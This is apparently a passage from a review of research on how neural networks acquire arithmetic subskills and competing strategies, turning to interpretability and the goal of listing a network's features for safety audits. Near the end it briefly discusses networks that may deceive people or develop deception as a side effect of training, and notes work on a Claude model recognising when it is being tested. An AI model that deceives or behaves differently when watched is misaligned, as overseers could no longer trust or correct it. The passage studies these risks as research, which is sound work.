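Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, ask why a network learns the parts of a task in a particular order, which is closer to a generative explanation. They trained small networks from scratch on addition alone, using a million problems such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, each with four random numbers between 0 and 999. Unlike Llama3-8B, these networks read and write one digit at a time.

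The researchers defined the subskills in advance. For addition, each subskill is getting one digit of the answer right (thousands, hundreds, tens or units). They measured the error rate for each digit throughout training.

The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. Children taught column addition work in the opposite order, starting with the units because each column may carry into the next. The networks still learned the thousands digit first when the researchers had them write the answer with the units digit first, which should have suited the school method. The order was also the same with different random starting weights, in networks up to ten times larger, and in a billion-weight version of Pythia already trained on a large amount of text.

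Zhao and colleagues explain this order by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another:

mutual information = uncertainty about Y − average uncertainty about Y once you know X

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. To illustrate the argument with a smaller problem, suppose a network adds two random digits from 0 to 9 but has information about only the first, which is 7.

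- *The tens digit.* The total reaches 10 if the second digit is 3 or more, so the chance that the tens digit is 1 is 70%. If the first digit had been 2, the chance would have been 20%.
- *The units digit.* The second digit could be anything, so every units digit from 0 to 9 is still equally likely. The first digit has told the network nothing.
- *The units digit, if the network also knows that there is a carry.* The second digit must now lie between 3 and 9, so the units digit must lie between 0 and 6.

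Averaged over all the possible first digits, the amounts are as follows:

| What the first digit is informative about | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| The tens digit | 0.28 bits |
| The units digit | 0 bits |
| The units digit, when the carry is known | 0.42 bits |

The two digits together determine the units digit, so a network can learn it. But one of them alone doesn't help predict it, so the network has no partial success to build on. For the tens digit, even a crude guess based on one number is more accurate than chance.

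Zhao and colleagues prove that their four-number task has the same structure. The hundreds digit of any one number helps predict the thousands digit of the total. No single digit helps predict a lower digit of the total until the carry from that column is known. To get the thousands digit right, the network has to estimate the carry from the hundreds column. That estimate makes the hundreds digit of the total learnable, and the process can then repeat for the lower digits.

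The training records fit this explanation. For each digit in turn, the mutual information between the input and the network's predictions rose towards the level in the training data at about the time the errors on that digit fell. However, the researchers did not look inside the networks, so they do not know whether the networks represent a carry.

### Scrambling the top digit

If learning the higher digits makes the lower ones learnable, a network that cannot learn the thousands digit should fail to learn the others. To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3 and left the other digits correct. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, the network still got the hundreds, tens and units digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing.

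This result is striking because the training data still contained the correct lower digits. When the network writes the units first, it writes the thousands digit last, so the random digit is not part of its input when it predicts the others. But the random digits might have disrupted learning by adding noise to every weight update. Another test therefore used correct answers but kept errors on the thousands digit from affecting training. The error rate on the lower digits again stayed near 90%.

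Scrambling the other digits had less consistent effects. With the answer written backwards, scrambling the hundreds digit kept the network from learning the units and left it with errors on more than 20% of the tens, but scrambling the tens digit did not stop it from learning the units. With the answer written in the usual order, scrambling the hundreds digit only slowed learning. The network learned the tens after about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000, and the units after about 200,000 instead of 40,000. The thousands digit therefore seems to be necessary for learning the others in this task, but learning a lower digit does not always depend on learning the next higher one.

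The networks learned the digits in a different order when multiplying a long number by a single digit. They learned the units digit early, while learning the others from the highest place down. The correlational explanation can account for this exception too, since knowing one factor may considerably narrow down the units digit. If one factor is 5, for example, the product must end in 0 or 5.

The choice of subskills also affects what the results seem to show. While the networks were still getting the lower digits wrong, their answers already clustered around the right total, and the spread narrowed with training. An observer could therefore say that a network learns to estimate the total increasingly closely, without mentioning digits. An estimate that is usually within 50 of the total will get most thousands digits right and most units digits wrong. Zhao and colleagues derive the order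 in which their subskills appear, but they chose the division into digits themselves.

The phrase "shattered compositionality" applies most strongly when a network learns several subskills at once and they interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to sort four numbers. Given a list containing 6589 and 6682, a network sometimes returned 6582 and 6689, which were not in the list. Such mixtures appeared in 6.6% of answers when the second and last digits implied opposite orders, as in this example, and in 3.6% when they implied the same order. The preschoolers in Siegler and Jenkins's study never adopted a faulty procedure, whereas these networks still combined parts of their procedures wrongly despite a low overall error rate.

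### Learning the most useful skills first

Another explanation for the order is that networks first learn the skills they need most often. The Quantization Model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats learning as the acquisition of many separate skills ranked by frequency. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend this idea to skills that build on each other. They derive an approximate rule:

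time to learn a skill ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand is the share of training examples that need the skill. Each weight update averages over many examples, so a skill that more of them need has more influence on the update. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn, given the skills the network already has.

In an invented example, skill A has a demand of 20% and a complexity of 10, so learning it takes 10 / 0.2 = 50 units of time. Skill B has the same complexity but a demand of 5%, so it would take 200. If learning A reduces B's complexity to 2, B takes only 40 more units after A.

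Minniti and colleagues first tested the effect of frequency alone. They trained a network on 64 equally difficult tasks. Each task was to determine whether two particular positions in a string of 0s and 1s held different symbols. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and when the network learned it.

They then used pairs of tasks in which the answer to one, the parent, could serve as a step in solving the other, the child. When the child tasks were only slightly more frequent than the parents, the network learned the parents first. When the child tasks were five times as frequent, it learned most of them first, apparently without using the parents as steps. The mix of training examples can therefore affect both when a network learns a task and how it solves it, but predicting which of several workable strategies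 it will use is a further problem.

Frequency cannot explain the order in which the network learns the digits in four-number addition, because every problem requires all four digits equally. Under Minniti and colleagues' rule, the order must then come entirely from differences in conditional complexity. Mutual information gives a reason to expect the units digit to be harder to learn until the network can estimate carries. The two explanations are compatible, because frequency sets the order among equally difficult tasks, while correlations help determine how difficult each task is.

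However, the rule can fit any order of learning if researchers judge a skill's complexity by how late it appears. Mutual information avoids this problem because researchers can calculate it from the training data before training. Minniti and colleagues used a rougher measure in their most realistic experiment, where a network learned to turn numerals such as 346 into words. They estimated complexity from how widely the training changes for each skill were spread across the network. Skills that appeared later tended to be rarer and to have lower ratios of demand to complexity, as the rule predicts. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the rule on a large language model or on ordinary text.

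Their results also suggest that the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues saw build up gradually in Pythia could each have formed suddenly, at different times. In the experiment with 64 tasks, the network learned most tasks this way, and its average error fell smoothly. An average over thousands of Pythia's neurons, at checkpoints 10,000 training steps apart, would look gradual whether or not each heuristic formed suddenly.

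The same checkpoints could be used to test whether Zhao and colleagues' explanation holds outside their small networks. In 226 − 68, the first number alone limits the size of the result, but its last digit gives no information about the result's last digit if the second number could end in any digit. If the explanation holds, neurons for ranges of results should appear before neurons for final digits. Nikankin and colleagues averaged the development of all their heuristic types, so their curve does not show which came first.

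## From 2025: deriving a network's choice of strategy from its training

Zhao and colleagues explain why a network learns the parts of one task in a particular order. A network, like a child, can also have several complete strategies for the same problem. Since 2025, researchers have tried to use a network's training data and length of training to predict which of two strategies it will use and when it will switch.

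### Answers from the weights and from the prompt

Training stores information in a network's weights, which researchers call in-weight learning. In in-context learning, the network uses information in its prompt to handle something new without changing its weights. A language model needs only its weights to name the capital of France. But if a user writes that "dax" means "add 3" and then asks for dax 4, the model has to use the definition in the prompt.

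On some tasks, either approach works. If a picture has the same label throughout training and the prompt also shows the picture with its label, the network can remember the label or copy it. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and other researchers found that a network may learn to use its prompt in this way and then lose the ability as training continues. These networks got worse at new problems that they could solve only from the prompt, whereas a child who moves from counting to recall can still count when asked.

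### Drawing balls from an urn

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why networks gain and lose this ability. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three kinds of task. The simplest uses urns that each contain several types of ball in fixed proportions. For each training sequence, a program picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. The network receives the balls one at a time and predicts the next, but is not given the urn's identity.

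The researchers compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor stores every urn from training. It works out how likely each urn is to have produced the balls so far, and averages the urns' proportions using those likelihoods as weights. The generalising predictor stores no urns and assumes that any proportions are equally likely:

P(next ball is type k) = (number of type k so far + 1) / (number of balls so far + number of types)

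Suppose the balls are red or blue and the network has trained on two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%. A new sequence starts with four red balls and one blue.

- *Memorising.* The mostly red urn would produce this sequence with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082, and the other urn with probability 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.006. The weights are therefore 94% and 6%, and the chance that the next ball is red is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 77%.
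- *Generalising.* The chance of red is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 71%.

If the balls come from the mostly red urn, the memorising predictor is closer to the truth. But if they come from a new urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, the generalising predictor correctly gives red a 50% chance after 50 of each. The memorising predictor gives it 30%, the proportion of red balls in the stored urn that fits best.

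Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 urns. With few urns, the networks soon behaved like the memorising predictor. With an intermediate number, they first came close to the generalising predictor and later moved towards the memorising one, a shift that Singh and others had found in 2023. With many urns, they often stayed closer to the generalising predictor throughout the usual 100,000 training steps. The networks showed the same pattern on the other two tasks, fitting lines to points and classifying items.

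### Fit against complexity

The memorising predictor is almost always more accurate on the training sequences, so it is odd that a network ever generalises first. Wurgaft and colleagues approach this through rational analysis, the method behind ACT-R's memory equation. Rational analysis explains behaviour as the best response to an environment under certain limits. For networks, they assume two limits, a preference for simple solutions and diminishing returns from further training.

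The theory expresses the balance between the predictors as a single number, η:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2

share of the memorising predictor = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

The network's prediction should then be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by their shares. The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training sequences, on average.
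- K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest program that does the job, which nobody can compute. The researchers instead compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and took the smallest file.
- α, β and γ are the three numbers they fitted. They set how quickly the value of further training declines, how heavily complexity counts, and how much weight the evidence carries overall.

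The first term of η grows with training, while the complexity term stays the same, so the simpler predictor dominates early and the more accurate one later. Adding urns increases the data the memorising predictor must store, which increases the complexity term and delays the change. Giles and colleagues' model of children scores strategies similarly, multiplying simplicity by performance.

An invented example shows the effects of more training and more varied tasks. Suppose that α is 0.5 and γ is 1. With 64 urns, ΔL is 0.05 and the complexity term is 10. With 256 urns, the complexity term rises to 20. ΔL drops to 0.04 because a larger collection better represents the full range of possible urns.

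| Training steps | 64 urns: η | Share of memorising | 256 urns: η | Share of memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 0.7% | 4 − 20 = −16 | under 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 50% | 8 − 20 = −12 | under 0.1% |
| 90,000 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 99.3% | 12 − 20 = −8 | under 0.1% |
| 250,000 | 25 − 10 = 15 | over 99.9% | 20 − 20 = 0 | 50% |

Quadrupling the number of urns delays the switch by a factor of more than six. If there are so many urns that the two predictors give almost the same answers, ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

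### How well the equation predicts behaviour

To test the equation, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs at 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks, and kept the other 20% for testing. They never used the networks' weights. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, varying sequence length, network width and other settings, with 11 training runs in each set.

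The equation predicted the networks' outputs closely, explaining an average of 97% of the variance on the line-fitting task. The mean rank correlation was 0.97 on the urn task, and the mean agreement was 0.92 on the classification task. An earlier method fitted a separate weight for each combination, so it would need over 900 weights for many of these sets and could not predict combinations it had not been fitted to.

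The equation also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising would grow faster than the number of urns. However, the last two networks to switch did so later than predicted. At this end of the range, the researchers trained one network for 10 million steps.

The measure of complexity is the weakest part, because a short program is not necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. In three sets of classification conditions, the networks memorised small numbers of items much more readily than the equation predicted. The researchers compensated by multiplying the estimated size of the generalising predictor by five, in effect adding a fourth adjustable number in those cases. The equation also fails at the start of training, when it implies that an untrained network generalises perfectly, so they applied it only after a minimum amount of training.

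Wurgaft and colleagues supplied both predictors. They chose these two because one is the best possible for the tasks in the training set and the other is the best possible for the wider range from which those tasks came. But they could write them down only because they had generated the data themselves. The theory derives how much weight each predictor gets and when the balance changes, much as Siegler's 1988 program learned when to use strategies that he had written.

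### Strategies that share parts

The equation describes a network's behavior but not the mechanisms that produce it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined those mechanisms in a transformer with two layers of attention heads. Each training sequence contained two labeled handwritten characters, followed by another drawing of one of them for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the sequence or remember it from earlier training.

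The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to see whether the network was copying a label or recalling it from training. Early in training, the network mostly copied the label next to the matching character. Later it mostly gave the label from training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. It was right 98.7% of the time when the correct label was present but next to an unrelated character, and hardly better than chance when the label was missing. This strategy, which can be called constrained recall, combines memory and copying.

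The two strategies use the same second layer:

1. *Copying.* The first layer adds information to each label about the character just before it. The second layer finds the label whose character matches the new drawing, and copies it.
2. *Constrained recall.* The first layer processes each label by itself, probably by linking it to a typical drawing of its character, though the researchers could not confirm this directly. The second layer again finds the best match and copies the label.

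Singh and colleagues showed this by combining layers from different checkpoints. When they replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the network still switched from copying to constrained recall at the usual time. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network kept the mix of strategies it had at that point. The strategies therefore share the second layer but compete for the first.

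Sharing helps to explain why the network learns to copy at all. The researchers trained another network on sequences whose labels kept changing, so that only copying would work. It made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the original network. Copying is thus easier to learn when the network can also learn constrained recall, although constrained recall eventually replaces it.

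A further test showed that timing also matters. The researchers gave a new network the second layer of a network that had practised only constrained recall. This helped the new network learn to copy if they took the layer after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not earlier or later. Once constrained recall had fully formed, copying did not appear even on data that allowed it.

Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model, which in simplified form is:

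loss = (copying error + μ) × recall error + c × conflict

Training reduces the loss, and the conflict term in the loss disappears only when one strategy no longer uses its part of the first layer. Both strategies' errors depend on the same second-layer parameters, so progress on one strategy helps the other. Recall has more parameters to learn and therefore develops more slowly. The network learns copying first and keeps it if μ is zero, but if μ is above zero, even perfect copying leaves some loss, so the network eventually switches to recall.

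This suggested a way to make copying last. In the original data, the prompt and the question usually contained different drawings of the same character, which makes matching harder. When the researchers used the identical drawing in both places, the network kept copying. Copying also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network during the training they ran. The result fits Wurgaft and colleagues' equation too, because identical drawings reduce memory's accuracy advantage.

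But their equation measures the complexity of each predictor separately, so it cannot represent parts shared between strategies, or one strategy making another easier to learn. Minniti and colleagues' conditional complexity comes closer because it depends on what a network has already learned. However, the circuit that Singh and colleagues found cannot be the general reason networks stop using their prompts, since Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same loss in a one-layer network without such a circuit.

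### Stored ranks and step-by-step inference

Most people know that a windmill is larger than a toaster without working it out. But if they hear that Ann is taller than Bea, Bea is taller than Cat and Cat is taller than Dee, they may need several steps to decide whether Ann is taller than Dee. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and networks use two strategies for such comparisons. One compares stored ranks, and the other follows the stated relations one at a time.

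The strategies should produce opposite effects of distance, meaning how far apart the two items are in the order. Stored ranks are slightly inexact, so items far apart are easier to tell apart. Following the relations takes more steps for distant items, and each step is another chance to go wrong. In this invented example, each stored rank has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and each step succeeds 95% of the time:

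| Distance | Right answers from stored ranks | Right answers from step-by-step inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 74% |

Russin and colleagues had 40 people learn the order of seven items from feedback. On a later test with these items and no useful information on the screen, accuracy rose with the distance between items in the order. Accuracy fell with distance on a test with new items, where the screen showed the relations between neighbours. Response times rose steeply with distance for the new items, but not significantly for the familiar ones. Children's solution times differ in the same way between counting and recall.

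The researchers then tested 18 language models on familiar questions about real orders, such as countries by population, and on new questions that described the heights of people with made-up relations. In 15 of the 18, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar questions and fell on the new ones. When models could write out their reasoning first, 18 of 19 needed more written reasoning for new questions than for familiar ones, and the amount grew with distance.

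When the prompt contradicts what someone already knows, the two strategies give different answers. Another 99 people read statements ordering nine animals by weight and had to answer according to the statements. Accuracy rose with distance for those whose statements matched the real order and fell with distance for those whose statements were shuffled. Language models showed the same conflict. Without written reasoning, they usually did worse when the prompt reversed a real order than when it matched it. More reasoning improved accuracy on reversed orders in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic.

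Distance effects could have other causes, so the researchers also disabled parts of the networks. When they erased the information about rank from each item's internal representation in small transformers, the networks did much worse at comparing familiar items but could still reason through new relations. When they disabled two attention heads that read the prompt, the networks did much worse at reasoning through new relations but could still compare familiar items. Both kinds of intervention had similar effects in Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights. These strategies therefore seem to depend on largely separate parts, unlike copying and constrained recall in Singh and colleagues' network.

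They can still interfere with each other during learning. When Russin and colleagues disabled the attention heads that read the prompt while a small network was learning an order, the network later compared familiar items more accurately. They liken this to an older experiment in which people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning an order. These people later did better on pairs they had not seen together, though each group had only 11 people. The interference probably occurs because reasoning that already gives the right answer leaves little error for the weights to correct. In Siegler and Shrager's program, by contrast, every answer a child works out strengthens her memory of it.

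### Which strategy the training data favour

Storing an order is worth the effort only if the same order keeps coming up. Step-by-step inference works for any order but takes time on every question. Russin and colleagues therefore predicted that repetitive training would lead to stored ranks and varied training to step-by-step inference.

They tested this by training small networks on 100 different orders of the same items, with a cue to show which order applied. They varied how unequal the frequencies were, using a Zipf distribution:

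frequency of the rth most common order ∝ 1 / r^z

When z is 0, each order makes up 1% of the training. When z is 2, the most common order makes up 61%, and when z is 4, it makes up 92%. As z increased, the networks became better at comparing familiar items and worse at reasoning about new ones. With z between 2 and 4, they did well at both. So a network can have both strategies if one order makes up most of its training but others still appear often enough.

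Conflict between the orders mattered more than their number. Networks that learned up to ten orders remembered them better when each order had its own items than when every order arranged the same items differently. Wurgaft and colleagues' theory accounts for the number of tasks and how well each predictor fits them, but these results suggest that researchers should also consider whether the tasks contradict each other.

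Russin and colleagues first trained the small networks on worked examples that wrote out each step, just as preschool had taught the children the sum strategy, so the networks did not invent step-by-step inference. The experiment shows how strongly each strategy develops with different training data. The language models had no special training for the task, but nobody varied their training data, so the evidence linking data to strategy comes only from the small networks.

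### A neural version of the 1984 program

The small network that Rahman and Shrager built, called the Small Math Model, chooses between recalling a sum and counting on fingers. In place of the associative strengths in Siegler and Shrager's program, the network gives each possible answer a probability. It then judges its confidence from the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of their overall uncertainty:

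entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The model counts if the entropy is too high. Treated as probabilities, the associative strengths used earlier have an entropy of 1.12 bits for the peaked set (2 + 1) and 2.27 bits for the flat set (3 + 5). With a limit of 1.5 bits, the model would recall the answer to 2 + 1 and count to get the answer to 3 + 5.

This rule differs slightly from the 1984 one, which checks the strength of a single answer. If two answers each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is only 1 bit, so the entropy rule would treat the model as more certain in this case than for 2 + 1, even though both answers are equally likely. Under the 1984 rule, the program would recall an answer less often in this case than for 2 + 1.

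The answers from finger-counting become training examples for recall. Rahman and Shrager found that the use of finger-counting peaked just as accuracy began to rise quickly, then gradually fell to zero, with several smaller peaks along the way. For 3 + 4, the network at first tended to answer 3 or 4, repeating a number from the problem. By the end of 50,000 training cycles, it gave 7 a probability of almost 1.

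The model's rise and fall comes from learning, but Rahman and Shrager built in both strategies and the rule for falling back on counting. The model handles only the numbers from 1 to 5, and they do not compare its curves with children's data. They suggest that because its problems share one representation of each number, it could eventually learn which properties of numbers make a strategy work well. In ASCM, the modellers had to specify such properties themselves.

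### Whether language models shorten their worked steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. If practice affected them as it affects the Small Math Model, they would come to need fewer written steps for the same problems.

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) report such a change in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*. (This is Mukul Singh, not the Singh of the copying experiments.) They trained language models on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. At first, the written reasoning grew longer with little gain in accuracy. Accuracy then rose, and the reasoning stopped growing when accuracy peaked. After that, the reasoning became shorter while accuracy stayed level. The trained models also did well with written reasoning switched off.

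This is weak evidence for a general rule. The main curve combines several models and tasks, so some models could behave differently from the combined curve. The model descriptions are also inconsistent. The same DeepSeek model appears to have 7 billion weights in one place and 23 billion in another.

It is also unclear why the reasoning became shorter. In Hansen and colleagues' model of children, each count reduces the reward, which favours shorter strategies, whereas the reward here depended only on whether the final answer was right. The share of reasoning that was both correct and complete fell even as the answers improved. The models may have learned to do some steps internally, but may also have learned to guess the answer from the form of the question. Their accuracy on subjects they were not practising dropped quickly once the reasoning began to shrink, which suggests they were becoming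 more specialised.

A network may also begin to recall parts of a calculation while still writing out every step. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a language model with 86 million weights on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. The examples followed GASING, a teaching method in which pupils calculate from left to right. To add 27 and 48, a pupil first adds the tens digits to get 6, then the units to get 15. The pupil then changes the 6 to a 7 and writes 5 after it, giving 75.

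The model learned the order of the steps before it learned the small sums inside them. Early in training, it already relied on the right earlier steps. Blocking its access to those steps disrupted its predictions more than blocking unrelated ones. But it made mistakes such as adding two digits wrongly, and fewer than 10% of its final answers were correct. Accuracy then rose to about 60% as these errors became rarer, and ended above 80%.

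Over the same period, the correct digit became easier to read from the model's internal state just before the model wrote it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir interpret this as the model developing mental arithmetic, in which it recalls small results directly. However, any network that is about to write the right digit should contain information about that digit, whether it recalled or calculated it. A better test of recall would be to train the model on some small sums much more often than others. If the model recalls the results, the frequent sums should become accurate first, even when they are no easier to calculate.

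## Whether an account of training can replace a list of heuristics

If researchers could work out a network's heuristics from its training, they would not have to find them neuron by neuron. This is attractive because training is much easier to describe than the weights it produces. But many people who list a network's parts want to show that it contains nothing dangerous, and a general account of training may not be enough to show this.

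### A short recipe with a long result

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, but after training, the network's knowledge is spread over millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that they know nobody who can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, even though anyone can read its weights. They conclude that, for now, people understand these networks best through their design, their learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces. They conjecture that the same is true of brains.

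Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list would omit many rules that still matter. In 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of the smaller versions either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the world itself. A person knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle would supply those facts.

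Arithmetic is different, because a few rules are enough to add or subtract any two numbers. The complexity of the world therefore can't explain why Llama3-8B uses hundreds of heuristic neurons for a subtraction. How the network learned is a more likely explanation, so arithmetic should be one of the easier cases for replacing the list of heuristics with an account of training. If such an account can't predict the heuristics for addition, it is unlikely to predict what a network has learned about balloons.

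However, the recipe is short only if it leaves out the training data, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data compactly. Zhao and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues could describe their data in a sentence or two because they had generated it. For a language model, researchers would have to summarize the training text, for example by how often each sum appears, and show that the summary is enough to predict the heuristics.

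Lillicrap and Kording also allow that someone may yet find a compact description of a trained network. They suggest a demanding test for such a description: whether a programmer could use it to write a working network without training. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, reports a small success of this kind in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). He says that he and his colleagues understood the curve detectors in one vision network well enough to rewrite that whole circuit by hand.

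### What a part's history can reveal

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks work. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticises the habit of examining only the finished network. She compares the network's parts to an animal's features. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects of training, or may have mattered mainly because something else could develop from them. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be any of these.

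Switching the neuron off can test whether the network uses it, but the result can mislead. Saphra notes that an intervention can put a network in a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the altered part belongs to its usual method. Testing one neuron can also miss how several neurons work together. How the neuron developed during training provides separate evidence about whether the network uses it.

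She proposes only that researchers repeat their analyses on several checkpoints, as a supplement to studying the final network. She accepts that researchers can show what a neuron responds to without knowing its history, and that claims about causes need experiments. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she made the stronger claim that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand why anything in it works.

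A later experiment shows how history can help. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained small transformers on puzzles whose letters change meaning with each prompt. In the simplest kind, the letters stand for the hours on a clock. On a three-hour clock with k = 0, b = 1 and f = 2, the prompt might contain "bb = f", because 1 + 1 = 2, and then ask for "bf". The answer is k, because 1 + 2 brings the hand back to 0. Since the letters are reassigned in the next prompt, the network can't memorize the answers and has to work them out from the facts it is given.

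In the question "kf", k stands for zero, so the answer is f. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, one attention head raises the scores of both letters in such a question, including k. This looks like a mistake in the finished network. The checkpoints show that the network began to promote both letters early in training, when it got about half of these questions right, as it would by picking one of the two letters at random. Later, another head learned to lower the score of the letter that stands for zero, so the two heads together favor the right answer. The researchers still had to inspect the trained network to find these two parts of the method, and the checkpoints then showed how they developed.

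### Going through every feature

Much of the interest in listing a network's parts comes from safety research. Tests can show that a network deceives people on some inputs, but not that it never will. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research, Olah asked for ways to reverse-engineer networks so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) contains an early statement of the more specific plan, which is to go through all of a network's features. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture, though Olah says he has no fully satisfactory definition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls the plan "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream.

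The plan needs a complete list because it has to support a claim that something is absent. A researcher can show that a network has a neuron for even numbers by finding one, but to show that nothing in the network produces deception, she has to check everything, and a single unexplained part leaves the question open. By this standard, Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue is far from finished, since 9% of the important neurons matched none of its patterns.

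Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes a complete list harder to obtain. In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network with five neurons had to store ten features. When each feature was present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When each was present at most 4% of the time, the network assigned each feature its own pair of neurons. Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, so all ten features fit, and they rarely interfered because they rarely appeared together. But each neuron belonged to four pairs, so a researcher labelling neurons one by one would find that each responds to four unrelated features.

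A layer of 14,000 neurons, about the size of those in Llama3-8B, has about 98 million pairs of neurons, so the list of features could be much longer than the list of neurons. Researchers try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list. These entries are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but their interpretability doesn't show that the list is complete.

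Olah (2023), a supporter of the plan, still calls it vague and highly speculative in *Interpretability Dreams*. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the more basic concern that checking every feature may be a poor strategy if networks don't consist of features in as strong a sense as the plan assumes.

Some prominent researchers have since given up on complete understanding. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of networks, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but when he spoke to Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he wanted to combine partial understanding with other safety techniques. Wiblin describes the new aim as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That could be very useful, but it can't support a guarantee, because repeated searches will probably find the concepts the method can detect but will never find the other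 10%.

Nanda's team explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason came from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a simple adjustment to the model's activations worked better in that case than more complex methods. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that still describe a network faithfully. Orgad, Barez, Saphra and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge either kind of research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field.

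An account of training would not avoid the problem of completeness. Even if researchers could show that nothing in the training data rewards deception, a network might still develop it as a side effect of something else. They would have to rule out every such route, which would be very difficult, as is finding every heuristic for a list.

### Four predictions a replacement would need

For most other purposes, researchers could do without a complete list of heuristics if they could predict from a network's training which kinds of heuristic form, how much each contributes, when the mix changes, and which inputs that particular network gets wrong.

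Researchers have used training least to predict which kinds of heuristics form. Wurgaft and colleagues specified both of the predictors in their equation themselves, and Zhao and colleagues chose the digits as subskills. Todd and colleagues listed five possible ways to solve their puzzles and then tested the network for each. The design of the task ruled out some heuristics, since a network can't learn that a letter stands for an even number if the letter means something else in the next prompt. But ruling out one family of heuristics is much easier than deriving from training which ones will form.

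Besides copying facts and using the zero letter, the network can answer by elimination. On the three-hour clock, "bk = b" and "bb = f" leave k as the only possible answer to "bf", because adding b to different hours always gives different results. The network can also chain facts together, so on a larger clock it could work out 2 + 2 from 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4. The table gives the share of training questions that each method can solve, averaged over prompt lengths. Each row counts only questions that the methods above it can't solve.

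| Method | Additional questions it can solve | When the network learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 67.9% | Early, in a sudden step |
| Copy the fact with its first two letters reversed | 12.1% | Soon afterwards |
| Use the letter that stands for zero | 4.2% | Later, and gradually |
| Eliminate impossible letters | 2.7% | Together with the zero method |
| Chain several facts | 3.6% | Last, and only partly |

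From the percentages alone, a researcher would correctly expect copying to come first but would wrongly expect chaining to come before elimination. Chaining takes more steps, so the order still fits the rule that Minniti and colleagues proposed, in which a skill's complexity matters as well as its frequency. However, this explanation was made after the result was known, and nobody had measured the methods' complexity in advance.

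The percentages also measure how many questions each method could solve, which may differ from how often the network uses it. They depend heavily on which questions are included. When the researchers removed every question that copying could answer, elimination could solve 39.1% of the rest and the zero method 28.7%. Together, the five methods covered slightly fewer questions than the network got right, both in training and on this harder test, so the network may have other methods not on the list.

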